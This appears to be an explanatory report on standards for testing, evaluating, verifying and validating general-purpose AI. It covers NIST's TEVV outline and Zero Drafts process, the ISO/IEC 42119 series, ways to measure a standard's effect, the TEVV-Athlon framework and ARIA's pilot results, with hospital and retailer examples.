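# Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Standards for General-Purpose AI, and the Role of Voluntary Industry Input

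## What TEVV means and who writes the standards

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks whether an AI system meets its specification and serves its intended use. Engineers checked bridges, aircraft and accounting software in this way long before AI. The older methods do not suit general-purpose AI well, meaning models, and systems built on them, that can do many tasks their developer did not specify in advance. Several U.S., European and international bodies are now writing TEVV guidance for general-purpose AI. Most of that guidance is advisory, and the companies that build the models help write it.

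### Four terms

People who work on AI often use "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" interchangeably. In July 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement laboratory, tried to distinguish them in its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on the subject. In the *Outline*, evaluation is the general concept, verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods of evaluation.

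NIST uses "evaluate" to mean determining, in numbers or words, how far something meets a set of criteria, with both the criteria and the method defined and written down. A retailer buying an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds might evaluate three vendors' products on quality of answers, price and handling of personal data. It might read the vendors' documents, interview their existing clients or watch its staff use each product for a week. A manager's good impression at a sales demonstration would not count as an evaluation, because nobody set the criteria beforehand.

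Verification checks whether a product meets its specification. NIST takes the definition from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, under which the output of design and development must meet the input requirements. Suppose the retailer asked for an assistant that replies within three seconds, never offers a refund above £50 and passes the customer to a person on request. The vendor verifies the assistant by checking it against those three requirements.

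Validation checks whether a system suits its intended use. An assistant could meet every line of the specification and still be the wrong purchase for the retailer, perhaps because most customers write about damaged goods, which the specification doesn't cover, or because a third of them write in Polish. According to NIST, the practical difference is that a vendor can verify a system from the specification alone, while validation requires knowing the use, the context and what the organisation needs.

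Testing, the narrowest of the terms, means measuring one or more characteristics with a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. The retailer could give the assistant 500 old questions with agreed answers and count the matches, or send it a thousand queries at once to see whether it slows down. The same test can support both verification and validation. The count of matches helps to verify the assistant if the specification required 95% correct answers, and it also helps to validate the assistant if the questions came from the retailer's own customers.

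Much evaluation is not testing. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator can break down into small metrics that a computer can score, or treat as a broad concept and measure by surveying users. The small metrics tend to be more reliable, in that a second run gives the same result, but they may be less valid because they may not measure what users cared about.

These definitions are still a proposal. In August 2026, NIST listed the TEVV standard as only an outline, though it released a separate draft on evaluation that month, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Usage also still varies. "Red teaming", which roughly means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, has several meanings within AI and others outside it, and NIST wants its standard to avoid such conflicting meanings.

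### Why general-purpose AI strains the definitions

Verification needs a specification and validation needs a known use. A general-purpose model comes with neither fixed in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit whose members are AI developers, explained to NIST why requirements are harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Nobody can prove the classifier correct, and its answers are only probabilities, but it has a single task and the ways it can fail are well understood. A hospital can therefore write down what it requires, for instance that the classifier find a given share of true cases with no more than a given share of false alarms. Users of a general-purpose model might ask it for tax advice, a eulogy or code that breaks into a network. Its developer cannot list everything it will turn out to be able to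 do, let alone state an acceptable result for each task.

The Forum had an interest in stressing this because it went on to ask for separate guidance that would draw on its members' own practices. NIST, which did not have that interest, had described much the same problem. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is generally infeasible for large models, and many evaluations produce likelihoods instead of definite measures. The results also go out of date because an AI system's surroundings change, and sometimes the system does too.

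The retailer avoids only part of this problem by knowing exactly what it wants the assistant for. As NIST describes the supply chain, the developer of a model understands it deeply but seldom knows what resellers, service providers and end users will do with it. The end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. So the company that knows enough to verify a model tends not to be the one that knows enough to validate it. Even if the retailer validates the assistant for refunds, it learns little about how the same model will respond when a customer asks about something else.

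Some of the most contested evaluations are neither verification nor validation. The Forum notes that advanced models may have capabilities in biology and cybersecurity that could lead to large and irreversible harm. No client ordered those capabilities, and no product description lists them as an intended use. Checking for them is evaluation in NIST's broad sense, and somebody has to choose the criterion.

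### Models and systems

An evaluator also has to be clear about whether they are examining a model or a system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of both terms. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the model definitions described a model only by its place within a system. For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure of the calculations that use those numbers). They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

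The retailer's model might be one that thousands of other firms also rent. The retailer's system consists of that model, the retailer's written instructions, a link to the order database, a filter that blocks abusive replies and the chat window on the website.

Findings about a model do not automatically hold for a system built on it, or vice versa. The Frontier Model Forum points out that deployed systems usually add safeguards to the underlying model, so they often behave differently from it, and that some risks appear only in a particular application. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model. Its findings leave out the surrounding infrastructure, where an attacker may well get in.

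The boundary between model and system can also affect who is held responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of the AlienChat application were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy changed the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

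### Who writes the documents and what force they have

Documents about TEVV can look alike but differ in whom, if anyone, they bind. A guideline is advice that an agency such as NIST publishes, and it has no legal force of its own. A voluntary consensus standard is a text that interested parties have agreed on in a standards body, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. A regulation binds everyone within its scope, while a contract term binds only the parties to the contract.

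The same words can appear in all four. For example, a guideline might advise evaluators to record which questions they used in a test. The retailer's vendor is free to ignore that advice. But if the retailer copies the sentence into the purchase contract, the vendor must provide the record, and the retailer can sue if it doesn't.

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and has no regulatory power. It studies measurement methods, runs evaluations, publishes guidelines, takes part in the work of standards bodies, and convenes a consortium through which companies contribute. Its centre for advanced AI started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible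 Innovation, approved of CAISI's focus on security and model evaluation but said that lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps industry develop voluntary standards. It has a further duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it advocates abroad for some of the companies whose models it evaluates.

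International standards for AI that apply across industries come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States on the subcommittee. NIST plans to submit its TEVV text to INCITS/AI under a pilot project called Zero Drafts. The European counterparts are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. They are writing the standards that the European Commission requested to support the EU's AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how its members test their models and sends comments to standards bodies, but it does not write standards itself.

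### "Super intelligence" in document titles

The latest name of NIST's centre reflects a change of vocabulary across the US government, which President Trump ordered on 29 September 2026 in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in reports, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order's definition of SI incorporates the definition of AI already in federal law, so the law still covers the same range of technology.

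This is confusing because "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The federal usage does not require such abilities. In *SI measurement and evaluation*, for example, NIST now traces its work on "SI" to the late 1960s, when it began to evaluate automated fingerprint identification.

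Both sets of terms will remain in use for some time. In December 2026 NIST was inviting comments on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which concerns how much better people perform a task with ordinary, existing AI. The news list that carried this invitation also included older items about "AI" and "CAISI", and Giella found that some agencies had not yet switched terms. Anyone searching for federal guidance on testing AI has to try both terms.

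### What the AI Risk Management Framework asks for

NIST's general guideline on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*), predates the definitions above. Congress called for it in a 2020 act, and NIST published it in January 2023. It applies to any sector and is voluntary, although some US state laws have since referred to it. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and most of its guidance on TEVV falls under "measure".

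The preparation comes under "map", where an organisation works out what the system is for and where people will use it. The organisation also documents how it will design its tests and choose its data, and considers construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

Under "measure", NIST says organisations should test a system before they deploy it and regularly while it runs. They should document their test sets, metrics and tools, and measure performance in conditions similar to deployment. They should show that the system is valid and reliable, and record how far that finding holds outside the conditions in which the system was developed. They should also write down the risks they cannot or will not measure, and evaluate whether their metrics and procedures work. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts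 who were not front-line developers of the system.

TEVV continues throughout a system's life. At the design stage, evaluators check the assumptions behind the data and the intended context. During development, they validate the model. At deployment, they validate the whole system in the setting where it will be used, including user experience and legal compliance. Once the system is running, they monitor it, track incidents and errors, and give people ways to seek redress.

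In its 2023 framework, NIST advised that, ideally, the people who verify and validate should be different from those who test and evaluate. That advice is hard to apply under the 2025 definitions, which treat verification and validation as forms of evaluation. The framework's simpler rule, that the people who build a model should not also verify and validate it, still works.

For a general-purpose model, the difficult request is to measure performance in conditions similar to deployment. The retailer can do this with a few hundred of its customers' messages. But the company that trained the underlying model has a different deployment setting for each customer, and it has never seen most of them.

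NIST also declined to say how good a result has to be or to prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. It did write that development and deployment should stop while a system presents unacceptable risks, for example where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Otherwise, where no law or sector rule applies, organisations define a reasonable tolerance for themselves. A retailer could follow every item, record that its assistant gives wrong advice on one refund in ten, and still launch it because it had decided beforehand that this error rate was tolerable.

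## How a NIST draft becomes an international standard

NIST can publish a guideline on its own, but a voluntary consensus standard needs the agreement of a standards body, which can take years. NIST announced its Zero Drafts pilot project in March 2025 to speed up that process. It collects views from anyone who wants to send them, writes a full preliminary text (the "zero draft"), and offers the text to a standards body as a starting point.

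NIST started the project because people who work on AI standards kept saying that standards are developed too slowly for a technology that changes this fast, and that too few kinds of people help write them. Solving both problems together is hard because adding people to a committee tends to slow it down further. NIST's solution is to consult widely before the committee starts, when taking part requires only an email.

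### Topic, outline and public draft

NIST chooses the topics. It offered four and asked the public which to put first and what each should cover. It then picked two, TEVV and the public documentation of AI models and datasets, and adjusted them to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. The other two were a map of terms for the parts of an AI system and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, says NIST gets advice through emails, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, a working group on AI standards and its AI consortium.

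NIST next releases an outline or concept paper. It released the TEVV outline on 29 July 2025, less than five months after announcing the project, according to the law firm Akin's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). Comments were due by 12 September. Almost everything was still undecided, and NIST asked for objections to the general direction as well as to particular passages.

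NIST then writes the full text, publishes it as an initial public draft and revises it after further rounds of comments. It decides which suggestions to accept. By early December 2026, nearly fifteen months after the comment period closed, NIST had not published the initial public draft for TEVV, and its project page gave no date for it.

The documentation draft has moved faster. It was the first full text from the pilot, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standards work in the United States. The draft came out in July 2026, sixteen months after the project began, and contains templates for describing models and datasets. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. Documentation is probably the easier subject, since people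 can agree on what a description of a model should list without agreeing on how to show that the model works.

### What happens after NIST submits the text

After NIST submits the TEVV draft, the US committee INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to the international subcommittee SC 42 as a new project. SC 42 then decides whether to take it up.

From then on, NIST expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" to a national body, and it does not plan to maintain the text. NIST's staff can still argue for a passage, but so can the staff of any company on the committee. A company that failed to persuade NIST to drop a requirement can try again at INCITS/AI, and delegates from other countries may dislike the same requirement for their own reasons.

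People who emailed NIST but have no seat on a national committee may have to wait to comment again until a national body invites public comments on a late draft. The project therefore widens participation mostly while NIST controls the text, and the committees can later reverse any changes those people secured.

### The ISO/IEC ballots

The first ballot is on whether to start a project. For the current ISO/IEC 42007 project, ISO opened this ballot on 2 July 2024, and SC 42 registered the project on 14 November. ISO/IEC 42007 is a framework for setting up schemes for AI conformity assessment, which means formally checking that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements.

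A working group then writes or rewrites the text. Under the procedure in ISO (2026), the committee first studies a committee draft, which members can still change a great deal. When they reach consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard, which at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve. A final draft then needs the same level of approval in a confirmation vote. The 42007 project reached the draft international standard stage in August 2026, 25 months after the first ballot opened. Germany's standards body took public comments on that ISO draft (2026) until 3 November.

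SC 42 has used a shorter route for its documents on testing AI. They are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still too unsettled for a full international standard, and they skip the stage between committee draft and final draft. The route has still been slow. The committee registered the project that became ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems, in February 2022. According to ISO, the ballot on the committee draft opened in December 2024, 34 months later. Publication followed in November 2025, 45 months after registration.

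A zero draft could shorten those 34 months, because a committee that begins with a complete text has less to write. If SC 42 registered the TEVV project in early 2027, reached the committee ballot in only a year, and then took as long as it did with 42119-2, the standard would come out around the end of 2028. NIST's own preparation, which had already taken 21 months by December 2026, counts against any time saved.

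A draft can also fail at a late stage. In November 2022, SC 42 registered a project on verification and validation analysis in ISO's work programme as 17847, later renumbered 42119-3. A final draft came out in July 2025 (ISO, 2025) but went back to the committee that October. ISO recorded a second final draft in February 2026, and this was still the latest version available from ISO in August 2026, almost four years after the project was registered (ISO, 2026).

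### The standards that the TEVV draft has to fit

NIST has tried to make its draft easy for SC 42 to accept. The draft follows the usual ISO/IEC structure, keeps its definitions as close as possible to existing ones, and limits its normative references (the documents a reader needs to apply the standard) to ISO documents.

One of its two models is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risks. If the vendor of the retailer's customer-service assistant holds a 42001 certificate, an auditor has examined how the vendor manages its AI work, but the certificate does not show that the assistant handles refunds correctly.

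The other model is Part 1 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series on software testing. Part 1 sets out general concepts, and other parts cover test processes and techniques. The series was written for ordinary software, where a tester can usually say in advance what the right output is. A later part, 29119-11, describes the problems AI adds. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, explains that AI systems can be poorly specified and can also be non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs.

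The 42119 series adapts this older work to AI. Part 2, the overview that took 45 months, explains how to apply 29119 to AI systems and, according to ISO (2025), how to choose tests based on risk. For example, the retailer might test more heavily for promises of large refunds than for spelling mistakes. The 34-page document costs 159 Swiss francs, while NIST's drafts are free. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) predicts that the series will become "a cornerstone" for organisations that want trustworthy AI. SGS sells testing and certification, so it would benefit from this.

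Part 3, which went back to committee, may be the hardest to reconcile with NIST's draft. Its scope lists evaluation, alongside formal methods and simulation, as a way to carry out verification and validation analysis, whereas NIST's draft treats verification and validation as two kinds of evaluation. If both texts go ahead unchanged, SC 42 will have published two incompatible accounts of how testing, evaluation, verification and validation relate, which is the confusion NIST set out to remove.

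Part 7 covers red teaming and will define terms. ISO registered it in April 2025 and in August 2026 still listed it as an approved work item, the earliest stage after registration. Members of SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, are jointly responsible for it. Part 8 covers generative systems that take text and produce text, so it is the closest to the chatbots most people know. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026, but ISO listed it at the same stage as Part 7.

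### Why NIST kept the standard general

NIST proposed a general framework rather than a list of required tests because it judged that the field was developing too rapidly for specific or technical rules. Some methods are mature, such as those for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and an evaluator can count its mistakes on new ones. Methods for studying a system in the setting where people use it are still changing a lot. NIST moved particular methods to an appendix, which it described as "necessarily incomplete", and asked reviewers whether there was a better way to handle them.

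NIST also wanted one text for all sectors and all types of AI. The text's users would evaluate systems for different reasons, such as deciding whether a product is ready to sell or checking whether it conforms to a standard, so a required list of tests would suit few of them.

The history of 42119-2 supports NIST's caution. SC 42 registered the project nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the committee had chosen specific tests at the start, people who bought the document in November 2025 could have found detailed procedures for image classifiers and nothing useful about chatbots. A bad test is also hard to remove once it is in a standard, because buyers copy it into contracts, laboratories train staff to run it and developers tune their products to pass it. The committee might then need several more years to replace it.

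Business groups like general standards too. In its comment on the TEVV outline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised voluntary standards for leaving room to adapt as technology changes. Some of its member companies would have to do more work under a stricter standard.

A standard can be so general that almost any conduct satisfies it. Suppose the finished text requires evaluators to define their objectives and choose a suitable method. One vendor tests the retailer's assistant on 5,000 messages from real customers, while another uses 20 messages that its own engineers made up. Both can say that they followed the standard, because both have an objective and a method.

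People inside the standards system have made a similar complaint. The proposal for Part 8 of the 42119 series, which BSI, the British standards body, posted on its website, noted that the two existing projects on testing and evaluating AI gave only high-level guidance and did not distinguish between types of AI. It called for more specific guidance on generative systems and pointed to red-teaming guidance from Japan's AI safety institute, joint tests by an international network of such institutes, and open-source testing tools. If NIST adds another general text, people testing chatbots will still have to find specific tests elsewhere.

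A general standard can still constrain evaluators by requiring documentation. NIST's outline would have them record what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are and why they made certain choices. The vendor with 20 invented messages might still claim to conform, but the retailer could see that there were only 20. A documentation requirement is weaker than a required minimum and depends on buyers asking for the record and understanding it, but it goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests.

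NIST's choice seems right for a document that may not appear before the end of 2028, as long as somebody keeps more specific guidance current. SC 42 may not be able to do that, since its red-teaming project had not reached a committee draft after sixteen months.

### How to tell whether a standard has had any effect

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether a standard improved anything, which its publication alone does not show. Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote the report for NIST, but it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. She found very little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals, and even less on standards for emerging technologies.

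Lane starts with a theory of change, which explains in advance how the work is supposed to lead to the result. A standards body uses experts' time and existing research, holds meetings and ballots, and publishes a document. It controls those steps, but not whether anyone adopts the document or whether adoption leads to more trustworthy AI or faster innovation. The number of meetings and publications is therefore a poor measure of the effect.

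The effect of a standard is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so an evaluator has to estimate it from a comparison group. Suppose that in one year, vendors who adopt a TEVV standard cut their assistants' wrong answers about refunds from 10% to 6%, while vendors who ignore it go from 10% to 7%, perhaps because everyone moved to better models. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the standard can account for at most one of the adopters' four percentage points of improvement.

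Firms that follow a voluntary standard may well differ from those that don't, because firms choose whether to help write it and whether to follow it, and the ones that do may have been more careful from the start. Comparing changes over time, as in the example, removes a fixed difference between the groups, but it does not help if the careful firms would have improved faster anyway. Lane therefore wants the groups to differ only because of something outside their control, which is hard to achieve when adoption is voluntary. The comparison might also have to be with another standard instead of with none, and a product may follow several standards at once.

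Adoption is hard to measure. Lane suggests purchase and download counts, citations, surveys of potential users and checks of companies' published material for consistency with the standard. Each has an obvious weakness. For example, a company can buy 42119-2 for 159 francs and never use it. Checking for consistency works only if the standard is specific, so the generality that protects NIST's draft from going out of date would also make its effect harder to detect.

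Lane uses patient records to illustrate what a TEVV standard might do. Hospitals, laboratories and insurers identify the same patient in different ways, and the people who use AI to join their records often lack training in choosing between performance measures. One measure might reward finding every match, while another penalises joining the records of two different patients. A standard could require them to report which measure they chose and why it suited the task. An evaluator could check first whether reports had become clearer, and later whether misleading information in patients' files had decreased.

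That may take a long time. In agricultural research, the most common wait for a return on investment was 11 to 20 years, though Lane thinks results might come sooner in AI because of its pace. There may also be too few cases, or too many other changes happening at once, for a full evaluation. Nobody had applied the approach to standards of any kind when Lane wrote.

Lane writes that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation" and trust. The claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, where Lane explains how to test it and warns that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign products out of a market.

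Lane's most practical advice for the TEVV project is that evaluators should ideally start collecting data before a standard takes effect, from both the firms expected to adopt it and a comparison group. NIST has not yet published its text, so someone could still record how vendors test their systems now, including how many messages they try and what they tell customers about the results.

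## Choosing what to evaluate and by which method

If a standard prescribes no tests, each organisation has to choose its own. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for doing this, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, and took comments on it until 6 October. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations can use the framework to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. NIST intends it for many types of AI, from statistical models to agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

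### From an aim to a test plan

The framework has four stages: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate" (Marks, 2026, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*). A hospital could follow them to evaluate an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters to family doctors from patients' notes.

In the "articulate and organize" stage, the hospital decides what it wants to find out. Its aim of saving doctors time is too vague to test. After talking to doctors, pharmacists and patients, the hospital might settle on three objectives: letters should take less time to write, they should contain no more medication errors than they do now, and patients' data should stay inside the hospital. In NIST's 2025 outline for a TEVV standard, an organisation's requirements likewise shape the evaluation's objectives,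 which then determine its activities. Budgets and technical limits constrain both. The outline also lists typical concerns, which the hospital could use to look for gaps in its objectives. The list includes deliberate misuse, such as a member of staff asking the assistant about a neighbour's illness.

In the "define and construct" stage, the hospital makes each objective measurable. It might count a medication error whenever a letter gives the wrong drug or dose, or leaves out a drug the patient takes. Then it designs the assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. Evaluators test the system using "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The hospital's Blocks could be medication accuracy, writing time and privacy. Its Events could be a run of 300 past cases, an afternoon of staff trying to extract other patients' data,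 and a month's trial on two wards. Its Tools could be a scoring sheet for pharmacists, software that logs writing time and a questionnaire for doctors. One Event can inform several Blocks, as the ward trial would for writing time and accuracy.

The hospital collects its results in the "apply and measure" stage. Suppose pharmacists find medication errors in 9 of the assistant's 300 drafts (3%) and in 12 of the 300 letters doctors wrote for the same patients (4%).

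In the "synthesize and interrogate" stage, the hospital decides what it can conclude from those numbers. A difference of three letters in 300 could easily be chance, so the hospital should not announce that the assistant is more accurate than its doctors. If all the cases came from adult wards, the hospital has learned nothing about letters for children. It might let adult wards use the assistant while pharmacists keep checking the drafts, and hold off on using it in other wards. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, suggests asking what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test. The hospital could ask the same questions of a vendor that sends it an impressive test report.

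Marks also highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's Law, that a measure can stop being useful when it becomes a target. If the hospital scored only medication errors, the vendor could have the assistant paste the full prescription record into every letter. No drug would be missing, but the family doctor would struggle to find what had changed. NIST recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real use, so that a trick that improves one score is likely to show up in the results of another method.

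### What to do when certainty is out of reach

Even with a well-designed plan, the hospital cannot prove that the assistant will never invent a drug, because formal verification of large models is generally not achievable. But it can apply exact checks to some of the output. For example, an ordinary program could block any letter that names a drug missing from the prescription record. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public testing tools with built-in formal reasoning checks, and mentions an OpenAI system whose mathematical results came with proofs that others could check. Most of a discharge letter has no equivalent of a proof, but the drug list comes close because it can be compared with the prescription record.

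Engineers often manage complex systems by testing the parts separately and then testing how they fit together. NIST explains that this is hard with AI because models behave unpredictably and because components and users affect one another. For example, the assistant's search function might correctly retrieve two medication lists from different dates, and its model might accurately summarise its input, yet the letter could still mix old doses with new ones. Testing the parts still helps locate faults, but the hospital should judge the assistant on whole letters that doctors produce with it under ward conditions.

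Testing will never cover every condition. A hospital with forty wards, ten types of letter and five languages has 2,000 combinations to test, even before counting differences between patients. NIST intends its standard to give guidance on focusing tests where the risk is greatest. The hospital might test hundreds of letters for elderly patients on blood thinners and only a few for healthy people after minor eye surgery.

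Nine errors in 300 draft letters is an error rate of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.5%, and that range holds only if the 300 cases resemble future patients. The hospital can make that more likely by drawing its cases at random from the wards that will use the assistant, and it can report the range as well as the 3%. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many letters.

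They will also go out of date, for example when the vendor changes the model or the hospital starts prescribing a new drug. The hospital can rerun its 300 cases after each update and have a pharmacist check a sample of live letters every month. In a March 2026 report on monitoring, NIST (2026) considers such work necessary to track unforeseen outputs and drift, but describes the field's best practices, validated methods and common terms as still in their early stages. That June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

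The hospital and the vendor each hold only part of the information they need, but they can exchange some of it through their contract. The vendor can supply test records and notice of model changes, and the hospital can supply error reports without patients' names. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) specifies whether the developer, the implementer (here the hospital) or both should measure each metric, and whether to do so before launch, afterwards or both. For a health advice chatbot, for example, the implementer should measure user satisfaction after launch.

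NIST thinks that tests may never fully settle heavily debated questions, such as whether a system behaves ethically. If the hospital wants letters to respect patients' dignity, it can borrow interview methods from psychology and anthropology. Interviews are less precise than counting wrong doses, and a careless interviewer can bias the answers, but the hospital would at least learn which phrases upset people.

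### Which method suits which question

The hospital's plan uses several methods because each produces a different kind of evidence.

| Method | What the hospital can learn | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed tasks with a scoring rule | How often drafts for past cases contain errors | Whether busy doctors notice those errors |
| Red teaming: deliberate attempts to make the system fail | Whether someone can extract another patient's notes | How often this would happen in normal use |
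| Field test: use in a realistic setting | What happens to letters and working time on the wards | Whether rare failures lie ahead |
| User study: observing or questioning users | Whether doctors understand and trust the drafts | Whether the drafts deserve that trust |

The order in which evaluators use methods can matter. NIST suggests that an evaluator might interview users about their needs, then build a benchmark around those needs. Researchers also use user studies to measure human uplift, by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't.

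NIST tried combining methods in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan travel. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones, since an application that gives away the ending of a series might also give away private or dangerous information.

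Each application could undergo three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its guardrails, the rules on what it may tell a user. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an application could not pass by refusing everything. In field testing, people used it for a meal, trip or series they chose. Annotators then assessed the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

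The same application scored quite differently at different levels of testing. In the example scores that NIST (2025) published, where 10 is the highest risk, a meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. An application for television series scored higher in field testing (4.29) than in model testing (2.29). Model testing alone would have made the meal planner look much riskier, and the television application safer, than field testing did.

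Part of the gap arises because NIST included users' opinions in the field-test score but not in the model-test score. Even on the five annotator questions used at both levels, though, the meal planner averaged 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing. The prompts may explain more of the gap. All eight model-test prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a wish for the food to be as raw as possible. Field testers planning their own dinners probably made fewer dangerous requests.

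In all three published examples, the overall score is the worst score from the three levels. This prevents a good field test result from hiding a serious failure at another level, but it also means that the meal planner's overall score came from eight questions about a barbecue.

The field tests were not entirely realistic either. The instructions told people to imagine planning a meal or a trip, and nobody had to use the plan. NIST hopes that field testing can show whether, how often and for whom an interaction does good or harm. The hospital's ward trial could come closer to showing this, since real patients would depend on the letters. Human judgement also has limits. In the pilot, four annotators made 964 risk assessments, and in 111 of them they could not determine whether the application had violated a guardrail.

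ARIA does not certify products, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using it for oversight or reporting. ARIA is useful to the hospital as a model for its own evaluation, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations in the same style.

### What counts as red teaming

In ARIA, red teaming means that human testers use hostile prompts or stress tests to check whether an application keeps to its guardrails. Others use the term much more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the military. From 1812, Prussian officers played a war game in which red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, analysts at the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to assess the security of classified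 systems.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers still use red teaming to attack systems but have dropped the critical thinking that should go with it. They say too many red teams only look for flaws in a finished model, when they should also question the plan, the organisation and the people around the system. They propose red teaming the model and, separately, the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement. A red team at the hospital would then begin by asking whether it needs AI for discharge letters at all, since a better template might save as much time.

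OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) is a guide for security practitioners. It covers models, applications and AI agents, and its eight phases run from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair, but it concentrates on systems that somebody can attack.

The broad meaning of "red teaming" has more historical support, and a team that only types hostile prompts could miss the doctor who signs drafts without reading them. However, if the term can mean anything from an afternoon of prompts to years of organisational criticism, a buyer learns very little from a vendor's statement that it red-teamed its product. ARIA's narrow definition is easier to check because a buyer can ask who attacked the system, what access they had, how long they spent and what they counted as a success. In ARIA's questionnaire, NIST asked red teamers how many attacks they tried, how many worked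 and how much effort they needed.

Those details help only if somebody publishes them. About 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an ARIA exercise in October 2024 and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST had not released the results when the article appeared, so outsiders could not tell which of the 139 were serious.

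### Whether anyone can compare tailored results

One objection to TEVV-Athlon is that nobody can compare results if every organisation designs its own evaluation. Suppose a second hospital tests the same assistant and reports medication errors in 1% of drafts, against 3% at the first. The second hospital's patients may take fewer drugs, or it may count only errors that could cause harm. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, so they do not help a third hospital decide whether to buy the assistant. A vendor that runs its own evaluation could also choose the definition of an error that makes its product look best.

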